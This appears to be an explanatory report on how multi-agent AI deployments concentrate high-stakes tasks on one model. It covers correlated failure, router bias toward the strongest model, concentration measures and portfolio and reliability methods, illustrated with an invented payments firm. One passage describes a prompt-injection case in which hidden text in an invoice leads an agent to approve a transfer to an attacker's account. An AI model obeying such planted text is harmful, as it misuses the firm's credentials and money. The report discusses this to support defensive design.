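# Giving the Riskiest Tasks to the Most Capable AI Agent: Correlated Failure, Compromise and Alternatives

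## How work is shared out among AI agents, and why the riskiest goes to the strongest

An AI agent is an AI model with the instructions, tools and permissions it needs to carry out tasks, such as reading an invoice, querying a database or releasing a payment. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which two or more agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Each task in such a system usually goes to the agent most likely to do it well, which is sensible for any single task. Across a whole deployment, though, this tends to send the high-stakes tasks, whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, to a single model. A mistake, security breach or outage affecting that model can then disrupt all of them.

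Organisations come to run several agents because business units automate their own work separately, and the work overlaps. In an example from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues' earlier *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent that processes new hires must coordinate with IT agents that grant access and finance agents that set up the payroll. Many agents can run on one model, though, because many instances, or running copies, can share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. According to *LLMRouter* (2026), which presents software for building and comparing routers, designers conventionally build a multi-agent system on a single model that every agent shares. Many deployments therefore depend on one model before anyone has chosen a rule for allocating tasks.

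### Routers, orchestrators, escalation and reputation

A router is a component that chooses which model handles each request. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), reviewed 2,289 studies of routing and describe every router as doing two things: it inspects the request, then allocates it. Where the choice lies between whole models, most routers inspect the text of the request, and about a third also take account of price or delay. Slightly simplified, the designer's problem is to

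maximise E[quality of R(q) on q], subject to E[cost of R(q) on q] ≤ B,

where q is a request, R(q) is the model that the router picks for it, E is the average over all requests and B is the budget per request. Both quantities are averages. Unless the designer writes the stakes into the measure of quality, a failed refund of $10 and a failed transfer of $10,000 count the same, and no term records whether failures would arrive together.

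An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job into parts and assigns them to other agents. Reid and colleagues found that commercial coding agents in mid-2026 worked this way, starting several worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. The orchestrator is commonly a larger model than the workers, and every worker depends on the orchestrator's plan. Some designs set in advance which model does each type of work. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes one called Prometheus, which gives analysis, editing and the final choice of a code change to an advanced model, and retrieval and verification to a basic one.

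In escalation, by contrast, a cheap model starts the task and calls a stronger one only when it meets something difficult. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a current version in which one of the company's smaller models, Sonnet or Haiku, does the work and consults the larger Opus, which returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. Opus does not use the tools itself. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its advisor. A later comparison, in Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, put Sonnet 5 with advice from the stronger Fable 5 within 10% of Fable 5's own score on a coding test, at 63% of the price. The advice is short, typically 400 to 700 tokens (word fragments) in the April version, so the strong model produces very little of the text. It may still have a large effect on the result, because Anthropic's *Escalate hard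 decisions with the advisor tool* calls for consulting it before the agent commits to an approach, when the agent is stuck on a recurring error, and before it declares the task complete.

Allocation by reputation relies on each agent's record. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives the example of a marketplace where agents bid for tasks. Agent Alpha has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests, and ten security audits checked only by automated scanners. Agent Beta has completed just 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, but also 30 security audits, which human experts checked and found 85% successful. The marketplace ranks Beta higher for a security audit because it considers how well the record matches the task and how strong the checking was. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that without such refinements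 an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy work. They also propose that authority should grow with reputation, so that agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. Taken by itself, that arrangement would reinforce itself, because an agent that does well would get larger tasks and lighter supervision, while its rivals would get fewer chances to build a record on comparable work.

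### Why the costliest tasks collect in one place

Model suppliers give similar advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests a small, fast model for simple retrieval and a more capable one for harder tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a refund. Anthropic recommends starting with the most intelligent generally available model, partly because a capable model often needs fewer attempts and so costs less per task than its price per token suggests.

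Giving high-stakes tasks to the strongest model can be sound advice for each task and still concentrate risk. Suppose that a strong model errs on 1% of tasks and a cheap one on 5%, and that the strong model costs $1 more per task. If a failure would cost s dollars, using the strong model reduces the average loss from failure by 0.04 × s, which is worth the extra dollar whenever s is above $25. A task with $10 at stake therefore stays with the cheap model, while one with $10,000 at stake goes to the strong model, which reduces the average loss by $400. If a firm has 950 of the smaller tasks and 50 of the larger ones, the strong model receives 5% of the tasks and 98% of the money at stake. The second figure measures concentration risk, which is the share of total stakes that depends on one instance, model, family or supplier.

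The calculation is correct. The average total loss is the sum of the average losses on each task, so minimizing each one minimizes the total, whether or not the failures are correlated. But the same average can come from a few losses every month, or from many months with little or no loss and then one in which most of the large tasks fail together. Choosing an agent for each task separately does not take into account which of these patterns will occur.

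Routers in use can go beyond even this rule. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) reports that, as the budget grows, several send nearly every request to the strongest model, including requests that a cheaper one would handle just as well. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that most methods combine the error rate and the price into a single score. Such a score cannot distinguish a routing mistake that only wastes money from one that produces a wrong answer.

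There is less reason to give every task to one model when models have different strengths. *LLMRouter* tested systems in which a router chose a model separately for each agent. Six of the seven trained routers beat always using the largest model, and the best averaged 76.48 points against 71.48. So the largest model is not always the strongest, meaning the one with the lowest measured error rate on the tasks in question. Within one supplier's range, however, specialisation gives little reason to spread hard tasks across models. Anthropic describes its model classes as differing mainly in how hard a problem they can reliably handle, not in the type of work they suit. If that is right, the same class is the best choice for every hard task.

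Few designers of agent systems try to spread work evenly. Mai and colleagues found such load balancing in 43% of studies of routing inside a single neural network but in only 5% of studies of allocation among agents. Even load balancing may do little to spread risk, since balancing the number of requests does not balance the stakes. A deployment can give each of three models a third of the requests and still send all the high-stakes ones to the same model.

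### One instance, one model, one family, one supplier

A firm that approves a whole day's payments in one long session depends on a single instance of the agent. If a false statement enters that session in the morning, such as a claim that a supplier has changed its bank account, the agent may act on it for the rest of the day. Starting a fresh instance for each payment keeps the false statement from carrying over to later payments.

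Using fresh instances does not remove a fault in the model. If the model tends to read the European "1.500" as one and a half, fifty fresh instances will all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues observe that one flaw can repeat identically across many instances, a problem with no equivalent in a workforce of employees who think independently.

A second model from the same developer may help only partly. Models in the same family share training data, methods or a common ancestor. Sonnet and Opus belong to one family, so if Sonnet approves a firm's payments and Opus checks them, both may miss a type of invoice fraud if the developer's training data had few examples of it.

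The last level is the supplier, either the company that sells the model or the cloud that hosts it. Using several suppliers protects against different failures than using several models. A firm that rents models from three families through one cloud account has some protection against one model's mistakes, but it loses access to every model if the cloud fails or the account is suspended. Running the same model on two clouds protects against an outage at one of them but not against the model's mistakes. Product features can also tie a deployment to one host. According to its documentation, Anthropic's advisor tool works only through the company's own interface and not through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, which also offer ways to run models. A firm that builds its escalation on the tool loses the tool if it moves to one of those services.

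### Correlated failure, compromise and loss of access

In a correlated failure, many decisions go wrong at once from the same cause, without anyone intending harm. For example, a large customer changes the layout of its invoices, and the model misreads the total on every one. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Spreading work across model families should reduce these shared failures, though models from different developers also have some errors in common.

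Compromise means that an attacker takes control of an agent or corrupts what it does. Even without a break-in, a line of hidden text in an invoice may be enough to make an agent use its valid credentials to approve a transfer to the attacker's account. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and Tomašev and colleagues give it as a reason to grant access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task. An attacker can target the largest payments, whereas random errors affect payments of any size. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do, so the model that makes the fewest mistakes can also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. If taking over that model alone is enough to cause the harm, it is a single point of compromise.

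When a firm loses access to a model, the decisions assigned to it don't get made. Suppose the supplier's service goes down on the last day of the month, when salaries are due, and the firm has never tested another model on payroll. A withdrawn product or a sudden price rise can have the same effect as an outage. Tomašev and colleagues include the failure of a critical outside service and a spike in the cost of computing among the events that should make a system reassign work. Their point also applies to the component that reassigns the work, because a central orchestrator is itself a single point of failure.

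### Criticality, reversibility and verifiability

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes tasks by eleven characteristics, of which three matter most for deciding who should do them. Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. Reversibility is how far the task's effects can be undone. A draft email can be discarded, but sending it, deleting a database or executing a trade is final. Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to check the result. Tests can check code cheaply, but open-ended research needs expensive human review.

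When a reversible task fails, Tomašev and colleagues would let the system pass it to another agent automatically. When an irreversible and highly critical one fails, they would have the system stop at once or call a human. If checking a result would take too many resources, they would keep dividing the task until each part can be checked with an available test. They hold that work that is hard to verify needs either resource-intensive oversight or an agent that has earned high trust. Relying on a trusted agent usually takes fewer resources, so this work tends to go to the few agents with the best records. Dividing tasks can reduce that concentration, because a weaker or less familiar agent can safely take work that is easy to check.

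The same paper warns against that outcome. It lists "cognitive monoculture" among the threats to a whole network of agents. Over-dependence on a few underlying models or safety-training recipes creates a single point of failure from which failures can cascade. The paper argues that designs that pursue efficiency without enough redundancy become brittle. Its framework is an untested proposal, and it gives no rule for how much accuracy a firm should give up for diversity, a decision for which a designer needs numbers.

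### A firm with 1,000 payment decisions a month

In this example, which uses invented figures, a firm's agents make 1,000 high-stakes decisions a month about whether to release a large payment. A wrong decision either pays money the firm does not owe or blocks money it does. The firm can use three models, A, B and C, from different families.

| Model | Usual error rate | Chance of a fault in a given month | Error rate in a month with a fault |
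|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 30% |
| B | 3% | 1% | 30% |
| C | 4% | 1% | 30% |

A fault here is anything that makes a model go badly wrong for a month, such as a bad update or a new kind of document it misreads. The error rates apply to the decisions the firm assigns to that model. The firm can absorb ordinary mistakes, but more than 150 wrong decisions in one month would ruin it. Model A is the strongest of the three, so a rule that assigns each decision separately would give it all 1,000.

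## Measuring how much depends on one model

A firm can measure its dependence on one model by auditing the decisions its agents make in a typical month. It first lists every type of decision, including ones that look minor, such as choosing which invoices a human will review. For each type, it estimates the loss it could not recover from one failure and multiplies that by the number of decisions. A $10,000 payment that reaches the right supplier two days late therefore counts for much less than one that reaches a thief.

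Counting requests cannot replace this weighting. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a cheap model that answers 99% of requests correctly but fails on every question about how certain medicines interact. A service that used it for every request would meet a 99% accuracy target despite getting all of those questions wrong.

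The firm then traces each decision to the instance, model, family and cloud that it relied on. It should take this from logs of which model actually answered, because a router may have picked a different model from the one the designers had in mind. Here is a small invented example, in which all three models run on the same cloud:

| Decision | Model | Developer | Decisions a month | Cost of one failure | Total stakes | Share of stakes |
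|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release payments to suppliers | X | First | 200 | $4,000 | $800,000 | 80% |
| Match invoices to orders | Y | First | 300 | $400 | $120,000 | 12% |
| Answer suppliers' questions | Z | Second | 500 | $160 | $80,000 | 8% |

Model X handles 20% of the firm's decisions, but those decisions carry 80% of the stakes. A manager who looked only at the number of decisions would think the firm depended most on model Z.

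### The largest share and the Herfindahl index

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest share, which is 80% here. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, also takes account of how the other models divide the rest. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = 0.80² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.66

The index is 1 when everything depends on one model and 0.33 when three models have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of models with equal shares that would produce the same index. This firm's three models spread the stakes only as well as 1.5 models with equal shares would. If the firm had counted decisions instead of stakes, the index would have been 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 models with equal shares.

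The same calculation works at every level. Suppose the firm approves payments in one long session on each of 20 working days and starts a new instance for each of its other decisions.

| Level | Largest share of stakes | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 4% | 0.03 | 31 |
| Model | 80% | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Family | 92% | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Cloud | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |

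Because the index squares each model's share, it is proportional to the variance of the firm's losses under simple assumptions. Suppose each model has the same chance p of a fault in a given month, faults occur independently, and the firm loses everything at stake on a model that has a fault. The average loss is then p times the total stakes, however the firm divides the work. The variance of the loss, measured as a share of the stakes, is p(1 − p)H, where H is the index, so halving the index halves the variance. With p at 1%, the standard deviation is about 8% of the stakes for this firm, and would be just under 6% if its three models had equal shares. If one fault can affect several models at once, the risk is higher than the index indicates.

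A firm needs both measures. If one model has half of the stakes, the index is 0.50 when one other model has the rest and 0.28 when ten others share the rest equally. Losing the first model does the same damage in either case.

### Checkers, summarisers and fallbacks

The example so far counts only the model that makes each decision, but other models may influence the result. Suppose X also writes the account summaries that Z reads before answering suppliers. If X leaves out a dispute, Z may promise a payment that the firm does not owe. The $80,000 at stake in Z's answers then also depends on X, and X's share rises from 80% to 88%. Shares counted this way can add up to more than 100%, because one decision can depend on several models. The firm should still calculate the Herfindahl index from the deciding models alone.

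Advisors, checkers and fallbacks need the same scrutiny. If X reviews payments it approved, the firm still depends on one model, even though the process has two steps. If Y takes over when X is unavailable, the firm is partly protected against a fault in X, but not against an outage of the cloud that hosts both.

Giving agents different role names can completely hide their dependence on one model. *MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) describes a system in which a reasoning agent, a retrieval agent and a coding agent pass tasks to one another. All three are GPT-4 with different instructions. GPT-4 also generated the test tasks, which two people then checked, and it judges the open-ended answers.

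A model used as a judge can also affect which model gets the work. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) compared four of Google's Gemma 4 models and used one of them to judge all four. On a test of general knowledge, the judge gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although 82.1% of the answers with a readable choice were correct. The gap arose partly because a length limit cut many answers short. The researchers trained routers on these scores, so the judge's mistakes could influence which model the routers chose. They recommend using a judge from a different model family.

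### Why routers favour the strongest model

Accuracy requires some concentration on one model, but a firm can easily end up with more than it needs. *When LLM Routers Overpay* measured the excess on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and prices from 11 models. With a large budget, several routers sent nearly 100% of requests to GPT-4, the strongest of the 11. An oracle, an imaginary router that is given the quality of each model's answer in advance and picks the cheapest of the best, sent GPT-4 fewer than 20%.

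To find the cause, the researchers split the score that a router gives each model into two parts:

S_i(x) = S̄_i + r_i(x)

Here S̄_i is model i's average score over all requests, and r_i(x) is the amount by which request x raises or lowers it. Suppose that a strong model averages 0.80 and a cheap one 0.70, and that both would answer a particular request correctly. Because the request suits the cheap model, the router may add 0.08 to that model's score and only 0.03 to the strong model's. The request still goes to the strong model, which scores 0.83 against 0.78.

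A controlled test confirmed that the average is enough to cause the bias. The researchers created artificial scores and looked at choices between an expensive model and a cheaper one that did equally well. When the scores differed only by random noise, the expensive model won 50.0% of the time on RouterBench, so uncertainty about a request does not by itself favour the strong model. The expensive model won 79.3% of the time when the researchers gave each model a small fixed bonus in line with its general ability, but 48.7% when they shuffled the same bonuses among the models at random. Three other collections of requests showed the same pattern.

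Trained routers showed the same bias. One that predicts each model's performance by regression chose the expensive model in 97.6% of these equal cases. It did so in 98.6% when its scores kept only the averages, and in 46.0% when they kept only the request-specific parts. Two other designs behaved similarly. A fourth, which learns to name the winning model directly, showed little preference, choosing the expensive model in 53.0%. The routers also overused the strongest model on requests they had trained on, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the bias.

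The averages also carry information about ability, and the routers often made more mistakes when the researchers removed them. Their own router, EquiRouter, keeps this information but learns to prefer the cheaper of two equally good models. It matched GPT-4's accuracy on RouterBench at 89% of the cost. That saving is modest, given that 94.7% of the requests had at least two models at different prices that did equally well (or equally badly). Much of the work could have moved to another model without losing accuracy, but it is hard to tell in advance which requests could be moved.

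The study is about wasted money under generous budgets and does not weight requests by their stakes. Its findings probably still matter most for high-stakes tasks, because firms are least likely to set tight budgets for them.

RouterBench's models are also old. They include a 2023 version of GPT-4, the first two versions of Claude, and Llama 2, according to *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025). A newer study, *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, October 2026), tested six commercial routers in 14 settings and graded 26 recent models on questions from 17 benchmarks. At the same cost, no router beat a random choice between two well-chosen models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. One router, Orca, did 10.5 percentage points worse than that random choice. It had spread each type of question over dozens of models, so spreading work widely can worsen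 results when many of the models are poor value.

The difficulty of a question was only weakly associated with the ability of the model the router chose, never above 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most routers instead sent nearly all the questions from a given source to one model. Such a router could send all of a firm's payment approvals to the same model, which is another reason to list decisions by type.

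Wang and colleagues also asked how many models a router needs in its roster, the set from which it chooses. Even when the router had perfect information about each question's difficulty, a roster of two was always within one percentage point of the accuracy of the best roster of any size. Designers who care only about average accuracy and price therefore have little reason to keep a third model, and with two models the Herfindahl index cannot fall below 0.50. However, Opus 5 was only 1.6 points more accurate than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which cost 96% less. When two models from different developers are that close, work can move from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. The study used questions that a model answers in a single turn, and the gap may be wider on long agent tasks. It also measured average accuracy, not how much a third model would help when another one fails.

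Routers can come to favour a model other than the strongest. Garg and Sagtani trained routers that sent everything to the smallest model, because it was the correct choice in 79% of the training examples. The routers did the same when the researchers replaced their inputs with random numbers. An auditor should therefore look for any model the router favours, and compare that model's share of the stakes with the share on which it does measurably better than the alternatives.

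### Reputation that feeds on past assignments

The self-reinforcing effect of reputation can favour one agent even over an equally good rival. The update rule in *MetaCogAgent*, which changes only the record of the agent that did the task, is

new record = old record + 0.1 × (result − old record),

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose that agents P and Q are equally good, that both have records of 0.90, and that each task goes to the agent with the higher record. If Q fails its next task, its record falls to 0.81 and P gets all the work. After ten successes P's record is about 0.97, and a single failure lowers it only to 0.87. Q gets another chance only when P fails twice in quick succession.

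Wang and Shu reduce this problem by giving tasks to each agent in turn and letting an agent decline those it is unsure about. But their agents declined 41.5% of the hard tasks and only 10.5% of the easy ones, so past records had the most influence over who did the hard tasks. Other designs strengthen the feedback. The scheduler in *DRF* (2025) favours agents with a high reputation and a low cost, and gives more weight to their ratings of other agents. A successful agent therefore has more influence over whether its rivals can build a reputation.

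Popularity may have a similar effect. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents, one after another, to recommend songs, and showed each agent how many recommendations every song already had. When the list put the most popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did for all 13 models tested, though the effect was weaker in more capable models. Recommending songs is a matter of taste, so this is only indirect evidence about an orchestrator that can see how often each agent has been used.

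The feedback does not always lead to lasting concentration. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a simulation of 20 agents over 50 rounds. Under a rule that gave overloaded agents lower priority, a few agents did most of the work at first, but the work later spread out. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a simulation of a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Carriers earned ratings only from the loads they carried, and on the first day one carrier attracted up to 76% of requests. It then ran out of capacity and its price rose, so the agents tried cheap carriers that had no ratings. These carriers built up accurate ratings within the 30 days.

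When a firm buys access to AI models, price and capacity usually don't limit how much it relies on one model. The supplier normally charges the same price per token however popular the model is, and can serve most firms' entire demand. Unless the firm limits each model's share of the work, its preferred model can continue to get all of it.

A firm's own records may make its preferred model look irreplaceable. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* explains that deployment logs show how the chosen model performed on each request but not how the others would have performed. The survey describes a statistical method that corrects for this bias. A firm can also run a sample of past decisions through its other models and grade the answers.

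### The optimizer's curse

Even a fair test tends to make the best-scoring model look better than it is, because every measured error rate includes some luck and that model was probably luckier than the others. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose a firm tests three models on 400 past payments each, and all three have a true error rate of 3%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in each result, is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or about 0.85 percentage points. On average, the best score among three equally good models is 0.85 standard errors better than the true rate. That is about 0.7 points here, so the winner appears to have an error rate of about 2.3%. If the firm gives that model 1,000 decisions a month, the firm will expect 23 mistakes a month and get about 30.

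The curse also makes diversification seem to add more mistakes than it does. On average, the runner-up's error rate will appear to be about 3%. The firm will conclude that giving it 500 of the 1,000 decisions would cause three or four extra mistakes a month, when it would cause none.

The effect is smaller when the models really do differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with equal gaps between their true values. Models A, B and C in the payments example fit this pattern, with usual error rates of 2%, 3% and 4%. Treating the standard error as the same for all three gives these approximate results:

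| Past decisions tested per model | Standard error | Chance that A comes out best | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 1 point | 73% | 0.54 points |
| 1,160 | 0.5 points | 92% | 0.11 points |
| 2,620 | 0.33 points | 98% | 0.02 points |

With 290 tests per model, the firm has about a one in four chance of assigning its payments to the wrong model. The correction matters here because a mistake in the original simulation had put the overrating in the first row at only 0.22 points.

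Luck also inflates the top scores on public leaderboards, which have many more entries. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, which ranks 173 entries on 500 software tasks. The study repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the entries again, and measured how much luck had raised each new winner's score. It estimates that the two joint leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The study places 13 entries in a leading group that the test cannot reliably put in order. A firm that moved all its coding work to each new leader would often have switched for a gain that luck could explain.

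Choosing the model with the best result is still reasonable if accuracy is all that matters, but the firm should not use the same result to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by sharing the work. Xu and colleagues checked their method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points, and their correction reduced this error to 0.73. A firm can split its own test cases in the same way, choosing a model with one half and estimating its real advantage with the other.

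## Choosing between fewer errors on average and a smaller worst case

Whether a firm should accept lower accuracy to share work among models depends on how harm grows as errors accumulate. Suppose every wrong payment decision costs $1,000, whether it is the first that month or the three hundredth. On average, including occasional bad months, model A makes about 23 errors per 1,000 decisions and model B about 33, so each decision moved from A to B adds about $10 to the firm's expected cost. The firm should therefore give every decision to A, even if most of A's errors occur in the same month.

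*Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), the paper that founded portfolio theory, made the same point about investors. Someone who cares only about expected return should put all their money in the security with the highest expected return. Markowitz rejected that rule because sensible investors diversify, and concluded that they must also dislike risk. The rule is right for a company that doesn't dislike risk, meaning that it considers 300 errors exactly 15 times as bad as 20.

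Many firms are not in that position. Their staff may be able to trace and reverse 20 wrong payments a month but not 300, or the losses may use up the cash they need for salaries. Spreading the work makes sense when many losses at once do more harm than the same losses spread over time. But if the first leaked document does nearly all the harm, the firm is better off having its errors in as few months as possible, which is another reason to rely on the strongest model.

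### The variance of a mix

Portfolio theory measures risk by variance, the average squared distance of a result from its mean. The standard deviation, which investors call volatility, is the square root of the variance. If a share w of the decisions goes to model A and the rest to model B, the variance of the month's errors is

V = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_B

Here σ_A and σ_B are the volatilities each model would have if it did all the work, and ρ is the correlation between their monthly errors. The formula treats a model's errors as proportional to its share of the work, which is close to true when faults cause most of the variation.

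Suppose A's volatility is 20 errors a month and B's is 25. Whether B can reduce the risk depends on the correlation:

| Share of work | Volatility if correlation is 0.9 | Volatility if correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All to A | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 80% to A, 20% to B | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| 66% to A, 34% to B | 21.2 | 17.7 |
| Half to each | 21.9 | 18.2 |

At a correlation of 0.9, giving B any work raises volatility. At 0.3, giving B about a third of the work lowers volatility by 11%, even though B is the more volatile model.

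The dividing line comes from moving a very small share, ε, from A to B. This changes the variance by about 2εσ_A(ρσ_B − σ_A). The change is an increase if ρσ_B is greater than σ_A, so the lowest-variance choice is to leave everything with A when

σ_A ≤ ρσ_B

In the example, ρσ_B is 22.5 at the higher correlation and 7.5 at the lower one, while A's volatility is 20. Whenever ρσ_B is above A's volatility, the unrestricted formula for the best share gives A more than 100%. At a correlation of 0.9, it gives A 140% and B −40%. An investor can hold a negative amount of a security by selling it short, but a firm cannot give a model a negative number of payments, so it gives A all of them. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that forecasters meet the same problem when they combine predictions, because highly correlated forecasts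 tend to get negative weights unless the forecaster forbids them.

This condition ignores the average number of errors. If the firm instead minimises the average plus k times the variance, everything should stay with A when

μ_B − μ_A ≥ 2kσ_A(σ_A − ρσ_B),

where μ is the average number of errors a model would make if it did all the work. Suppose B would make 10 more than A. At the correlation of 0.3, A should keep everything unless k is above 0.02. In other words, the firm should share the work only if it would accept one more error a month, on average, to reduce the variance by 50.

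Adding more models gives diminishing returns. With N equally volatile models, equal shares and the same correlation between every pair, the variance is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. At a correlation of 0.3, three models reduce the volatility to 73% of that of a single model and ten reduce it to 61%, but no number of models can reduce it below 55%. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this limit the "law of the average covariance". In an example from the original 1952 paper, a portfolio of sixty railway companies is less diversified than one of the same size that also includes mines, utilities and manufacturers. Similarly, a fifth model from the same family would probably add less diversification than one from a different family.

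### Common and separate faults

Reliability engineers have a simple way to describe faults that strike together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the beta-factor model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits each component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures of that component alone. The second covers failures from a shared cause, which in this model disable every component at once. So β is the fraction of a component's failures that all the others share.

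Consider two pressure sensors on the same pipe, either of which can trigger a shutdown. Each has a 2% chance of failing unnoticed between one inspection and the next, and β is 10%. Using Rausand and Lundteigen's approximation, the chance that neither works when needed is

(0.9 × 0.02)² / 3 + (0.1 × 0.02) / 2 ≈ 0.01% + 0.10%

The shared causes account for only a tenth of each sensor's failures but nine-tenths of the remaining risk. A third sensor of the same kind would reduce only the 0.01% risk from independent failures.

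Engineers distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. If solids block the opening through which both sensors measure the pressure, the blockage is the root cause and the shared opening is the coupling factor. In the payments firm, the root cause could be a new invoice format, and the coupling factor could be similar training data or a program that converts every invoice to text before the models read it. If that program misread the total, three models from three developers would all receive the same wrong number. The firm can remove that coupling factor without changing any model.

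Choosing β is the hard part. Rausand and Lundteigen list expert judgement, checklists and operating data as the ways to do it. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, produces values between 0.5% and 10%. Humphreys's 1987 checklist gives 30% to a design graded worst on every factor.

The 30% may not be a worst case for AI models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. The best model got about 54 wrong, including 17 (32%) that every other model also got wrong. On a set of difficult programming problems, the best model failed 11, and all 18 models failed 5 of those. A group of three that included the best model would share at least as many of its failures, because only two other models would have to fail too. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, however, there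 was no question that all 52 models got wrong, perhaps because some guessed correctly. These results are only a rough check on the 30%, because they count failures on single questions rather than faults that last a month.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta-factor model to three AI agents that read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals and voted on the result. The agents' failure rates differed widely, so the researchers defined the common part as a fraction of the strongest agent's failures. Instead of measuring this fraction, they varied it from 0 to 1, which raised the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The increase was small because the strongest agent rarely failed and most of the estimated risk came from the two weaker ones failing together. The fraction matters much more when all the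 models have an equal chance of a serious fault, as in the payments example.

### The payments firm with one model and with three

If model A gets all 1,000 of the firm's monthly decisions, its 1% chance of a fault brings the average to

0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 300 = 22.8 errors a month

The firm has about 20 errors in a normal month and about 300 in a month with a fault, which is twice the 150 it can survive. Chance variation is far too small to move either kind of month across that limit, so the monthly risk of ruin is the same as the chance of a fault, 1%.

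Now suppose the firm gives each of the three models a third of the decisions. B and C have usual error rates of 3% and 4%, and the same risk of a fault as A. On average, A makes 7.6 errors a month, B makes 10.9 and C makes 14.2. The total is 32.7, about 10 more than before.

In return, a fault in one model is no longer fatal. If A has a fault, it makes about 100 errors on its 333 decisions, and the other two make about 23 between them. A fault in B or C leads to slightly fewer in total. Two simultaneous faults lead to more than 200 errors, which ruins the firm. If faults are separate, the chance of two or more in the same month is

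3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If 30% of faults are common, each model's 1% chance of a fault consists of 0.3% for a fault that strikes all three and about 0.7% for a fault of its own. The chance of ruin is then

0.3% + (3 × 0.007² × 0.993 + 0.007³) ≈ 0.3% + 0.015% ≈ 0.31%

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common fault. The average number of errors does not change, because each model has as many faults as before. (Very occasionally, bad luck would take a month with a single fault past 150 errors. That adds less than 0.005 percentage points to either figure.)

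| Policy | Average errors a month | Chance of ruin in a month | Chance of ruin in a year | Average errors in the worst 1% of months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 22.8 | 1% | 11.4% | 300 |
| Equal split, all faults separate | 32.7 | 0.03% | 0.4% | about 130 |
| Equal split, 30% of faults common | 32.7 | 0.31% | 3.7% | about 180 |

The last column measures tail loss, which is how much the firm loses in its rare, worst months. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The chance of ruin doesn't capture the size of these losses, only how often the firm crosses its limit.

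Whether the split is worth 10 extra errors a month depends on the cost of ruin. If 30% of faults are common, the split reduces the monthly chance of ruin by about 0.69 percentage points. Dividing 9.9 errors by 0.0069 gives roughly 1,400, so the split is worthwhile if ruin is more than about 1,400 times as bad as an ordinary error. At $1,000 an error, that is $1.4 million. A firm whose owners would lose $20 million should accept about $9,900 a month in extra errors to avoid an expected monthly loss of about $137,000. It should also consider whether having another model check A's decisions would give similar protection for less money.

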